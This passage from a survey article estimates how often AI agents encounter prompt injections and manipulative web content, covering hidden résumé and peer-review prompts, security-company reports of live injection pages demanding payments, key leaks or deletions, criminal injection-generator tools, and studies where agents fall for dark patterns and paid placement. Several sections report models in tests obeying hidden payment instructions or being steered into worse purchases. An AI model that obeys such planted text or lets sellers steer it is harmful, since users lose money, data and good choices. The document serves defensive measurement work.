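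The main detector looks for text that software would extract but a person would not notice: tiny type, text that nearly matches its background, and text that leaves almost no visible mark on the page. A language model then classifies each passage as an attempt at manipulation or an accident of formatting. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés. Based on hand checks, about 86% of its flags are correct. The false alarms include decorative text and fragments of watermarks.

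The true figure could be higher or lower than the 1% that Zhang and colleagues call a lower bound. Removing the false alarms lowers it to about 0.9%. Missed cases would raise it, but the researchers checked for them in only 100 résumés, all of which two different detectors had passed. They found no hidden text. That result is quite possible even if the detectors miss hidden text in one résumé in 100, which would double the total.

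More than 90% of the flagged résumés contain no instructions. Applicants hid keywords, such as lists of skills, or pasted in the requirements from a job advertisement. This can fool any software that searches for keywords, and applicants were already doing it in 2019, before language models commonly screened résumés. The published percentages imply that only about 140 résumés, or about 0.07% of all those examined, contain a hidden instruction, such as an order to recommend the candidate.

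Hidden keywords are also hard for general-purpose injection detectors to find, because they read like any other part of a résumé. Zhang and colleagues tested three such detectors on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained known hidden text. One caught seven of the 100, another caught five, and the third caught 87, but by flagging almost every résumé.

In the study's data, the share of résumés with hidden text peaked and then declined, although the abstract reports a noticeable increase over the past one to two years. In the employers' systems, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, about 1.2% in 2024, and 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%, but the estimated number of résumés with hidden text still grew because the total number of résumés grew faster than the share fell.

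The study does not show whether any of this text worked, because the data included no hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test live systems. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with invented résumés for an IT support job, using the older models DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. The advantage of an injected résumé shrank as more applicants used the trick and disappeared when most or all of them did. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), controlled experiments have found that hidden self-promotion helps when candidates are of similar quality and few others are doing it. At a rate of 1%, an applicant who cheats would usually have few rivals doing the same. However, many employers' systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this step discards a bare instruction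 to hire the applicant but keeps false qualifications.

### Hidden prompts in papers under review

Some scientists hide instructions in their papers that tell an AI reviewer to be favourable, but there is no sound count of how many do. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv in July 2025. Lin searched for known phrases and describes the result as a lower bound, not an estimate of how common the practice is. An author needs the prompt only during review, and conferences usually keep submissions private, so public copies mainly show the prompts that authors did not remove.

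Other searches of public papers are consistent with this. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026) examined the source files of 2.7 million arXiv papers and found nine with such instructions in disabled passages. These passages do not appear in the finished paper but may have been active during review. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes a scan of 3,257 papers accepted by the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The scan raised three alarms, all false, although the organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in accepted papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a preprint with an instruction hidden in a graph, in tiny letters of the same colour. The instruction is missing from the journal version.

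Conference organisers have hidden far more instructions in papers than authors are known to have hidden. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML 2026 put one in every submitted paper. The rejection figures suggest there were about 25,000 submissions. Each instruction told language models to include in the review two phrases that the organisers had drawn at random from a list of 170,000. This exposed 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by people who had used language models after agreeing not to. NeurIPS, another large conference, set a similar trap later in 2026. One of its reviewers told The Transmitter that he had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the text (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

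In the ICML organisers' own tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but four of the five models in the GitHub replay followed none of the attacks. This is probably because adding a phrase to a review is harmless and fits the task, while sending out an access token is harmful and doesn't fit the task. A model that refuses to leak credentials may still follow hidden text that asks for a small change to its answer.

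### Why the rates differ so much

| Where | What the researchers counted | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Known attack phrases aimed at AI systems | 8 |
| GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | All hidden text aimed at AI agents | 16 |
| GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | Hidden attacks only | 0.3 |
| Résumés | Hidden keywords and instructions | about 10,000 |
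| Résumés | Hidden instructions only | about 700 |

The rates differ partly because the studies define what they count differently. The web and GitHub totals look similar, but most of the GitHub findings are projects' messages to their own agents, a category the web crawls did not report. Counting only instructions cuts the résumé rate to less than a tenth, which is still over 2,000 times the rate of attacks on GitHub.

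Much of the remaining gap probably comes from motive. Almost everyone who sends a résumé wants a favorable decision and could gain from hiding a line of white text in it, which takes little effort and no knowledge of the employer's software. Most people who file an issue on GitHub just want a bug fixed, and a thief has to find a project whose agent holds something worth stealing.

That work also concentrates the attacks on a few projects, so the average can badly understate what one agent faces. Gemini CLI received four of the 43 attacks, in items numbered from 21,573 in March to 28,901 in August. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one series, so this is roughly one attack per 1,800 items, well over a thousand times the site-wide average. Measuring from the first attack to the last overstates the rate somewhat, but the data before June are incomplete, so the census may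 have missed other attacks on the project.

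## Security telemetry, decoys and reported incidents

Crawls and censuses count the hidden instructions that people have planted, but they cannot show how many an agent reads or what it does next. Network security researchers had a similar problem in the early 2000s. They knew that the internet carried a great deal of hostile traffic, but not how much of it an ordinary computer would receive, so they used decoys to find out. A *network telescope* records all the traffic that reaches a block of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a good reason to contact these addresses, so whatever arrives is an attack, a side effect of an attack on someone else, or a mistake. A *honeypot* is a decoy machine that records how people attack it.

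### Measuring the internet's background radiation

In 2004, Ruoming Pang and colleagues published one of the first broad studies of this traffic, which they named "Internet background radiation". *Towards Understanding Application Semantics of Network Traffic* (Pang, 2008) describes the work in detail. The researchers watched two unused networks at the University of Wisconsin, one at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, and a very large one with room for almost 17 million addresses. The average address received 928 TCP packets a day on one Wisconsin network, 664 at Berkeley and 130 on the very large network. TCP is the protocol that carries web pages and email. Timing explains part of the difference, because they recorded the large network in March and the other two around the start of May, when new worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) were spreading.

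About 99% of these packets were requests to open a connection, which reveal little about what the sender wants, so the researchers wrote software that replied as a real server would. For example, a sender might ask a web server for its front page, then test whether a certain feature was on, and send the attack only if both replies looked right. The researchers needed more than ten exchanges to identify one family of attacks.

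The results depended heavily on how the decoys replied. On March 29, 2004, a single attack on Microsoft's server software made up 84% of the activity aimed at web servers at Berkeley. That attack did not appear on the other networks, where 93% of the activity looked like brief probing. The senders were probably behaving much the same way everywhere, but to save storage, the researchers had set the decoys on those other networks not to answer the second request. Anyone who builds a decoy agent will face the same difficulty, since the owner of a web server can withhold an injection until a visitor behaves like the kind of agent the owner is targeting.

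A telescope that covers a known share of the internet also lets researchers estimate a rate for the whole internet. CAIDA, a research centre, runs one that covers one in 256 addresses, so it should receive about one in 256 of the probes from a worm that picks its targets at random. But much of what a telescope records is not hostile. In *Internet Background Radiation Revisited*, Wustrow, Karir and colleagues opened a block of unused addresses in 2010 and classified about 80% of the packets that arrived as the result of misconfigured software or equipment. They also found that traffic to a different unused block grew almost fourfold from 2006 to 2010.

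### What "survival time" meant

The Internet Storm Center, a warning service run by the security training company SANS, used reports of such traffic to calculate the "survival time" of a Windows computer without the latest security updates. Keizer (2004), in *Unpatched PC survival time in 16 minutes*, reported that it was about 40 minutes in June 2003 and 16 minutes on one day in August 2004. Hutcheson (2008), in *Survival Time on the Internet*, put it at around four minutes.

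The center calculated survival time as the average time between reports of unwanted traffic for a typical address, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. It assumed that most of this traffic came from worms and that any worm's probe would infect an unprotected machine. It did not connect computers to the internet and time how long they took to become infected.

Slashdot's *Estimating the Time-To-Own of an Unpatched Windows PC* reports that honeypot researchers in Germany found an average of 16 hours until infection, 240 times the four-minute estimate. The two figures could both be correct if a probe arrives every four minutes and one in 240 succeeds. The German figure may also be too high because, as a reader pointed out under Hutcheson's post, a honeypot that imitates only known weaknesses will record an attack on an unknown one as a failure.

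O'Reilly's *Four Minutes to Infection?* is too harsh in dismissing the four-minute figure as "total rubbish" and a marketing tool for SANS. The figure was a reasonable measure of how often attacks arrived, though a poor measure of how often they worked. A similar figure for agents, such as the number of pages an agent reads before it meets an injection, would have the same weakness unless researchers also knew how often agents obey the injections.

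### Unit 42's cases from live websites

Security companies now publish reports on injections aimed at agents, most of them based on *telemetry*, the data that their products and scanners collect. A report might show that someone planted an attack, that an agent in ordinary use read it, or that it caused a loss. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before, and the reports published so far deal almost entirely with the first.

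Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the most detailed report, *Fooling AI Agents*, in March 2026. Its best-known case, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, is a page that sells "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contains 24 injections, all meant to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve the scam. The scammer disguised them with invisible text, look-alike letters from other alphabets, several languages, and code that assembles the instruction only after the page has loaded, so if a filter caught one version, another might still get through. Many of the 22 techniques that Unit 42 lists appear on this page. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported injection of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case in which one has worked on an ad checker in use.

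Unit 42 describes twelve other cases, and most are much simpler. The attackers try to get agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, buy running shoes, sign up for a paid plan, recommend a fake betting site, delete a database, or print the word "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 rates the database request as critical and the cabbage request as low. It has little information on which attempts succeed, so it bases these ratings on what the attacker asked for and how bad it would be if an agent complied. A hidden instruction that no capable agent would follow can therefore get the highest rating.

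Unit 42's statistics also differ widely from those of the academic crawl by Khodayari and colleagues. Unit 42 classifies 14.2% of the intents it found as data destruction, while commands to delete files or databases made up only about 1% of the crawl's collection. It classifies 37.8% of the delivery methods as visible text, against 1.5% of the crawl's instances. The two teams probably looked at different parts of the web, since a security company's systems are built to find malicious sites. They may also have judged visibility differently, since Khodayari and colleagues checked it in a browser.

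Unit 42 publishes percentages but no totals. It must have found more than 250 affected pages, because 4.3% have .dev addresses and 4.0% have .org addresses, and a difference that small is impossible with fewer pages. The more serious omission is the number of pages Unit 42 scanned, because nobody can calculate a prevalence rate without it.

### Forcepoint's ten pages

Forcepoint, another security company, searched public websites for phrases such as "If you are an LLM" and published ten cases it found in April 2026. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes hidden text that tells agents to hand over secret keys, delete files or go to a payment link. Unit 42 had already reported one of the ten, the page asking for $5,000, so adding the two companies' cases together would count it twice.

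Sewani writes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but does not document any agent that obeyed. Several of the pages look more like jokes than attacks. One contains a request for a poem about corn, and another contains instructions for AI systems to credit the site's owner and keep inserting the word "cows". A third has the label "AI funnies" in its code. Sewani interprets the label as cover in case someone inspects the page, but the page may simply be a joke. The page with a request for a secret key also contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", which is what players in hacking contests call the hidden text they search for, so the page may belong to a puzzle.

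Sewani also takes the wording that several sites share as a sign of organised tooling. But people copying the same examples from the internet would also produce shared wording, and copying seems to have been common in the academic crawl too. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

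On a promotional page, Forcepoint calls the same ten injections "working attacks", which is more than its research established. Like Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, Forcepoint sells protection against injections, so it has a reason to present all ten as dangerous.

### Pages that ask agents to pay

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in July 2026, reports the clearest attempts to make money from agents. Mascellino (2026), in a news article with the same title, describes two campaigns. In the first, attackers built a page that looked like the documentation for a Python library, a package of ready-made code. In hidden text, they told any agent working on a coding task that it had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and explained how to send the money to a cryptocurrency wallet. In the second, attackers registered a misspelled version of the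 address of DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to tell agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one and rank it first.

Both campaigns used tricks to push their pages up in search results, which increases exposure to the pages without making them more common. In a crawl, the fake documentation would be a handful of pages among billions, but an agent that searches for that library is quite likely to open one. The first site also tried to cheat human programmers, so it could earn money even if no agent ever visited.

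Zscaler tested the pages on its own agent in an isolated environment, using 26 models. Four of them (15%) made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. The share of agents in use that would pay could differ, because some models have far more users than others. The request may have worked partly because the payment was small and looked like a normal step in the task, unlike an order to abandon the task.

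Whether a model accepted the fake DeBank site depended on what else the agent could see. No model accepted it when the real site was available for comparison. According to SC Media, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when the agent had read it alongside other websites but not the real one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the agent saw only the fake site and had to identify trusted DeBank sites. A list of known addresses would have given the agent a simple defence.

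These tests establish that some models would pay. Mascellino reports no payment by anyone's agent outside Zscaler's tests.

### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell software that writes injections. *Notes from Underground*, which the email security company Proofpoint published at the end of July 2026, describes four kinds of generator on closed criminal forums. They produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, and subscriptions start at about $150 a month. Proofpoint found the tools by monitoring the forums and examined samples of their output.

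The calendar tool is the most worrying of the four. It writes a meeting invitation whose agenda contains instructions to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. Some calendars add invitations before the recipient accepts them. If the recipient then asks an assistant to summarise the week, the assistant reads the agenda. Unlike an older scam that put harmful links in invitations, this attack doesn't need the victim to click a link, only to use the assistant normally.

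Other samples look less finished. One PDF file contains an instruction to send all spreadsheets to an email address, but the text is in a part of the file that an agent may never receive, and Proofpoint calls it debatable whether the attack would work. The file passed every scanner on VirusTotal, a service that runs many virus scanners on a file. This is unsurprising because the file was otherwise an ordinary non-disclosure agreement with no malicious code.

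Proofpoint describes the methods as "still experimental" and reports no victims. An advertisement for a tool doesn't prove that anyone has bought it or that it works. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have had little reason to switch to injection because deceiving people directly still pays well. It notes that most reporting on injection has come from research and speculation, not from attacks in use. The tools could change this by removing the need for skill, although a buyer would still have to find vulnerable agents that hold something worth stealing.

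Several news reports covered these tools in August 2026, including *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) and an article by Cybersecurity Dive. Both cite Proofpoint, so they add no independent evidence that criminals are selling the tools.

### How planted attacks turn into reported losses

News coverage of these findings often describes planted attacks as successful ones. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, writes that the injections found by Google and Forcepoint are "being executed against production AI systems", meaning systems that real customers use. Both companies found the injections in the text of web pages, but neither showed that a customer's system had followed them. SecurityWeek covered the Zscaler campaigns under the headline *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto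 Payments*, which is true only of Zscaler's test agent.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on the same two campaigns is *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026). The entry's summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, attributes "financial losses" to the campaigns, but Mascellino's account does not support this claim. Anyone who counts the database's entries to estimate how often agents cause losses will include this one, so the mistake can spread.

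Headlines can also make researchers' demonstrations look like incidents. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes Forcepoint's laboratory test of a single email summariser without safeguards. A July article by Constantin had a headline about "four July attacks" on AI agents, but its text makes clear that these were four pieces of research. In one of them, Manifold Security showed that a malicious browser extension could forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's email. The weakness was real, but the researchers carried out the attack themselves, and it required the victim to have installed the extension.

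The reports from Unit 42, Forcepoint and Proofpoint, and Mascellino's account of Zscaler's findings, do not identify any victims or stolen sums. This is only weak evidence that agents have caused no losses. The security companies mostly looked at pages and tools, and a scanner that finds an injection on a page does not monitor the agents that visit it. Victims may not notice a loss either, because a $3 payment for a licence key looks like a normal expense in an agent's records, and a recommendation for the wrong product leaves no trace of theft. Companies that discover a loss may keep it quiet. Better evidence would have to come from the agents.

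### What decoy agents and developers' logs would add

A decoy agent would combine the telescope and the honeypot. Researchers would give an ordinary agent routine tasks, such as comparing vacuum cleaners or fixing a bug, and record everything its software passed to the model. They could equip it with a fake password and a payment card that triggers an alarm when anyone tries to use it. If the agent carried a different fake password on each site, a later attempt to log in with one would reveal which site had stolen it. Researchers could also open every page in a normal browser to find sites that show injections only to agents.

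As of early December 2026, no research group appears to have published results from a large experiment of this kind. One obstacle is the number of pages a decoy would have to read. At the academic crawl's rate of 8 affected pages per million, a decoy that chose pages at random would need to read about 375,000 for a 95% chance of meeting at least one injection, or almost 19,000 tasks at twenty pages each. Researchers could reduce that number by sending decoys to places where injections are more common, but they would then measure exposure in those places rather than in ordinary use.

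Decoy agents also lack the telescope's main advantage, which is that almost all traffic to an unused address is unwanted. Every web page has content for its visitors, so researchers would still have to separate attacks from harmless text. Unlike a telescope, which only receives traffic, an agent chooses where to go, so the results depend on the tasks that researchers assign.

AI developers could measure how often agents meet and follow injections much more easily, because their agents already carry out millions of real tasks. A developer could use its logs to connect an injection to the page it came from, the user's request and the agent's next action. The logs would also cover email and shared documents. No developer appears to have published how many injections its agents meet per million pages or messages, or how many they follow. The closest public statement is from OpenAI, which said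 in November 2025 that it had not yet seen much use of the technique but gave no figures.

Even a simple count of injections would be useful if developers also reported how many items the agent read and what share of the injections changed what it did. Separate figures for web pages, email and code would help further, because the rates on GitHub and in résumés already differ so much. The logs contain private data, and detailed results could help attackers see which attempts worked, so developers have some good reasons for caution, but they could publish totals without revealing either.

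Such figures would have their own bias, because a developer can count only the injections that its detectors or reviewers recognise. An attack subtle enough to fool both the model and the filter would be logged as an ordinary page. Attacks would also appear to increase when the detector improved. Developers could correct for these problems by running the new detector on a stored sample of older traffic, and by having people read a random sample of the pages that the detector passed.

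## Pages that manipulate agents without giving orders

Suppose a shop wants the agent shopping for a vacuum cleaner to choose a particular one. The maker has paid for the top place in the shop's search results. The listing calls the vacuum a best-seller with over 10,000 buyers and includes three reviews that the maker wrote. The advertised price leaves out the battery, and the checkout page adds a two-year warranty unless the customer unticks a box. The agent buys the vacuum, with the warranty, and tells the user that it was the most popular choice.

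These pages contain no instructions, so a filter that looks for injected commands would let them through. A stricter filter could not simply block claims about popularity, because honest sellers make them too and the filter has no sales records to check them against. Teaching the model to recognize who is speaking would not solve the problem either, because an agent that correctly treats the whole page as data must still decide how much weight to give a claim of 10,000 buyers.

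The preselected warranty is a *dark pattern*, an interface design that deceives or pressures people into choices they did not intend to make. Other content, such as fake reviews, false claims of scarcity, and misleading charts, can mislead the agent about the facts. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) tests agents with pairs of misleading and honest charts. Some sellers also practise *generative engine optimization*, writing text so that AI search tools will cite or recommend it.

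### Interface tricks

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, built a mock shop, news site, streaming service and health portal with 14 dark patterns that they could switch on and off. One adds a warranty to the shopping cart without asking, and another is a cookie notice with a prominent button for accepting everything and a refusal option several clicks away. The researchers first ran six web agents, all using GPT-4o, on 32 tasks with every dark pattern switched off. They then ran 88 combinations of a task and a single dark pattern, three times each, while software logged every click. An agent counted as falling for the warranty if it went through checkout without removing it.

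The agents fell for the trick in 41% of runs on average, but the rate varied widely between agents. The last column below is calculated from the study's percentages for each outcome.

| Agent | Fell for the trick | Avoided the trick but failed the task | Fell for the trick, among completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72% | 12% | 72% |
| BrowserUse | 69% | 17% | 77% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 38% | 64% |
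| VisualWebArena | 31% | 56% | 31% |
| WebArena | 15% | 67% | 22% |
| Agent-E | 12% | 66% | 28% |

The three agents at the bottom look safe mainly because they often fail before they reach the trick. Ersoy and colleagues watched recordings of 50 runs in which these agents avoided the trick and failed the task. In most of them, the agent had got stuck at a pop-up or given up before reaching the trick. Counting only completed tasks more than doubles Agent-E's rate. The more capable agents still do worse on this measure, although the weaker ones may have completed only the easier tasks.

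The effect of a trick also depended on which others were present. BrowserUse ignored a donation advertisement on the news site when it was the only trick, but clicked on it when there were also three pop-ups. In two test scenarios, telling the agents exactly which trick to expect and how to avoid it made them fall for it about a third less often, but they still did so 43% of the time. A dedicated defence may do much better. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) reports that its system, Veer, avoided the unwanted outcome entirely in 20 of 22 categories on the same mock websites.

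*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) compared how agents and people respond to dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users, on the same pages. It used 600 tasks on generated websites, each with a control version that had no dark pattern, and 100 tasks on saved copies of real websites. On the generated websites, agents completed at least 98.7% of the control tasks but only 20–37% of the tasks with dark patterns, which worked in 60–79% of runs. The study also gave 200 people the same instructions, without mentioning dark patterns. They completed 81% of the generated tasks and fell for 31% of the dark patterns. On the copies of real websites, dark patterns worked on agents 55–71% of the time and on people 33% of the time.

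The gap between the agents and people was especially wide for claims about what other customers do. These claims steered the agents in 60–94% of runs and people, who have had years of practice at ignoring such messages, in 18%.

Cuvin and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are easier to manipulate. In one family of models, the tricks worked in 39% of the smallest model's runs and 74% of the largest model's. But the smallest model completed only 12% of its tasks, so in at least 49% of its runs it neither reached the goal nor fell for the trick. This problem, which also arose with Agent-E, could account for much of the trend.

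One case suggests that longer reasoning can hurt. With a small reasoning budget, Gemini 2.5 Flash closed a pop-up for an air fryer, dismissed it as marketing and chose a different product. With a large budget, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of a worthwhile product and chose the advertised air fryer.

### Steering with true information

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces and wrote 52 requests, each with exactly one best answer among about 70 products. They scored only whether the agent bought the right product, so an agent that gave up scored zero and couldn't appear resistant to manipulation.

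Every task had a control version, in which the marketplace favoured no product, and a version in which it promoted a random set of products that never included the best one. The marketplace promoted them using eight methods common in real online shops, including paid placement, search ranking, discount badges, low-stock notices and *drip pricing*, which reveals part of the cost late in the purchase. The products, their features and their final prices were the same in both versions, and nothing on the pages was false.

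Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs and 17.3% of runs with steering. GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting was the most resistant, and its rate fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 20 tasks that it always solved in the control, switching on one method at a time. The methods that decide what an agent sees first reduced its success the most, to 63% with paid placement and 75% with search ranking. Drip pricing reduced it to 83%, and notices about scarcity and popularity reduced it only to 98%.

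In a separate test, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Agents then looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Being noticed more often doesn't fully explain the purchases, because agents had looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs in its original place and never bought it.

Steering was even more effective with a larger catalogue. With 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol on a high reasoning setting found the best one in 90% of control runs. With steering on, it failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on the first page. The researchers then gave it a fixed written list of the user's requirements and a tool to check, before buying, whether it had searched enough. In a test of 15 runs, these additions raised its success rate from zero to 80%.

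Stronger models did better in this experiment, contrary to what Cuvin and colleagues found. On the same 20 tasks with all eight methods on, and at low reasoning settings, GPT-5 never succeeded, GPT-5.5 succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. A high reasoning setting raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate to 90%. The newer models and stricter scoring probably both contribute to the difference, so the older finding is a poor guide to current agents.

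Neither 17.3% nor 90% is an estimate of how agents do in real shops. The marketplace in this experiment never promoted the product that suited the user, as real ones sometimes do. On the other hand, Li and colleagues left out fake reviews, invented discounts and false scarcity, which an agent could meet online.

### What one sentence is worth

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller interventions. An agent had two product pages open and had to put one of the products in the cart. They added one line under one product's title, such as a claim that it was a best seller or the top pick of the review site Wirecutter, and compared the choices with those made when neither product had such a line. They tested 17 models on 50 pairs of products, and 30 people each made 50 choices from the same pairs.

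The added line made people about 10 percentage points more likely to choose a product. Its effect on the models ranged from a statistically insignificant drop of 4 points to a rise of 37. Only eight of the 17 models were affected more than people were, so the results for the added lines don't support Cherep and colleagues' claim that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. The largest effects, up to 62 points, came when the two products also had the same rating and price, but that version wasn't tested on people.

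The difference between models and people was clearer for star ratings. A higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in most models, compared with 5 points in people, an effect that could be due to chance. A seller trying to deceive agents might therefore gain more from fake reviews than from slogans.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much money a user could lose to a sales claim, which a change in percentage points doesn't show. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, they offered models two equivalent products, added a sales claim to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, the claim "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a 13% higher price, or about $17 on $130 headphones. A recommendation from audio experts offset a 20% increase on headphones but only 2% on a coffee machine, so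 its effect depended on whether the expertise was relevant. A notice that only a few were left offset no more than 2% for any of the six models compared, which fits its small effect in Li and colleagues' marketplaces.

These prices also depend on how sensitive a model is to price. Claude Sonnet usually chose the product experts recommended when prices were equal, but it switched as soon as that product cost slightly more, so the recommendation was worth only 1.6% to it.

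Sellers can also use an AI model to find wording that makes shopping agents more likely to choose their product. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* by giving a seller's agent sales data and having it rewrite a product's description. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's share of purchases in a quarter of the experiments. The average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on which model was shopping.

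The same researchers showed three models a page of eight products, shuffled the positions and attached labels at random. Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Allouah and colleagues found that a "Sponsored" label made all three models less likely to choose a product, while Li and colleagues found a large effect of paid placement in their marketplaces. The two results may be compatible, because Allouah and colleagues assigned the label independently of position, whereas shops normally sell the two together. Agents may penalise the label and still favour whichever product comes first.

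### Evidence from real websites

Dark patterns, which designers aimed at people, are common on ordinary websites. Ersoy and colleagues cite a 2024 review by the US Federal Trade Commission and international consumer protection networks, which found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of the websites and apps it examined, and more than one on 67%. The percentages count sites and apps rather than tasks, so an agent that only reads a product page may never meet a trick in the site's checkout. Still, an agent that shops for its user is far more likely to meet a dark pattern than one of the injections in the web crawls, which affect about eight pages per million.

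Text written to persuade AI systems is much harder to count, because good examples look like ordinary product copy. Buecheler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which specially written pages made publicly available AI search assistants promote one seller's products and disparage competitors'. As more sellers used the method, the assistants recommended all the products less often. Applicants who hid text in their résumés lost their advantage in the same way.

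The best field evidence of companies deliberately influencing AI recommendations comes from Microsoft (2026), which calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning". A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this in memory, it may favour the company in later conversations about something else.

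Like the promotional injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected, these links contain an instruction, but the visitor's own click sends it, so it reaches the model as the user's request. A defence that distrusts instructions in web pages would not apply. When the preference later takes effect, there is also no instruction for a filter to find, because the assistant already treats the preference as the user's own.

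Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free software generates the buttons, so adding one takes little skill.

Microsoft suggests that the technique is already widespread, but a count of 31 companies is not enough to establish this without the number of links or senders examined. Microsoft also does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the preference or whether any recommendation changed. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its assistant, Copilot. The count could also be far too low, because it includes only links sent through email, while most visitors would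 find the buttons on websites.

### Where manipulation begins

Persuasion is a normal part of selling, and a shop can legally put a clearly labelled advertisement at the top of its results. Any count of manipulative pages therefore depends on the definition of manipulation, and at least two definitions are defensible.

One standard is deception, under which content is manipulative if it is false or hides something the user would want to know. Cuvin and colleagues use the intent to deceive to separate dark patterns from advertising, and Buecheler and colleagues also use truthfulness as their criterion. By this standard, the vacuum maker's invented reviews and the preselected warranty are manipulative, but the labelled advertisement and a true claim about 10,000 buyers are not. The classification is the same whichever agent reads the page, so researchers can compare counts from different years.

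Someone has to check the facts to catch a false claim. A crawler can find a preselected box but cannot tell whether 10,000 people bought a vacuum, so a count made by a crawler will miss many of the lies. Software can judge style instead. The detector in *SCI-Defense* (2026) gives a low score to a plainly stated safety certificate and a high one to many endorsements meant to pressure the reader. This is practical on a large scale, but it could flag an honest seller who boasts and miss a dishonest one who writes modestly.

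The other definition is based on effect, so content is manipulative if it moves the agent away from the choice that best serves the user, even if every word is true. Li and colleagues measure steering this way, by comparing purchases with and without it. This definition covers the labelled advertisement and matches what users care about, which is whether they got the right vacuum cleaner.

Researchers can apply this test only if they know what the user wants and have a neutral version of the page, and a web crawl provides neither. The number of pages counted as manipulative also depends on the agent, so it would fall as models improved even if no website changed. The test also counts influences that nobody intended. In trials run by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the first of two options 56% of the time, but one option has to come first even when nobody is trying to influence the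 agent.

The same page can count as manipulation under one definition but not the other. Li and colleagues' marketplaces contain no manipulation under the deception standard, because everything on them is true, but they do under the effect standard, because they reduced correct purchases by 61 percentage points. Microsoft's 50 prompts are all deceptive, since the button's label leaves out the request to remember the company. None of them counts under the effect standard yet, because nobody has shown that they changed a recommendation.

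The deception standard is better for measuring ambient load because it describes what is on the web rather than one model's weaknesses. But it leaves out paid placement, which did more harm than any other single method Li and colleagues tested. Developers therefore also need controlled shopping tests, and should report the results separately from any count of deceptive pages.

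## Estimating how many attacks an agent meets

Someone who runs an agent wants to know how much harm to expect from ordinary use. An estimate has to combine six numbers:

**expected loss per day = pages read per day × share carrying an injection × share of those whose text reaches the model × share of those aimed at real harm × share of those that succeed × cost of a success**

Each share applies only to the cases left over from the one before, so combining shares from different studies can easily exclude the same cases twice. For example, the 3.9% success rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on plain-text pages may already count some injections that never reached the model as failures. Multiplying it by a separate estimate of the share of injections that reach the model would then subtract them again.

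### Which factors researchers have measured

Any estimate of how many pages an agent reads in a day is mostly a guess. *AX is the New AEO* (2026) reports that agents researching a business made an average of 1.8 web searches per task when its website was easiest for them to read, and 4.5 when it was hardest. These averages don't give the number of pages read per day, because one search can lead to many pages or none, and the number of tasks depends on the user.

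About 8 in every million random public pages contain an injection. Nobody has published the equivalent figure for pages that agents choose to open.

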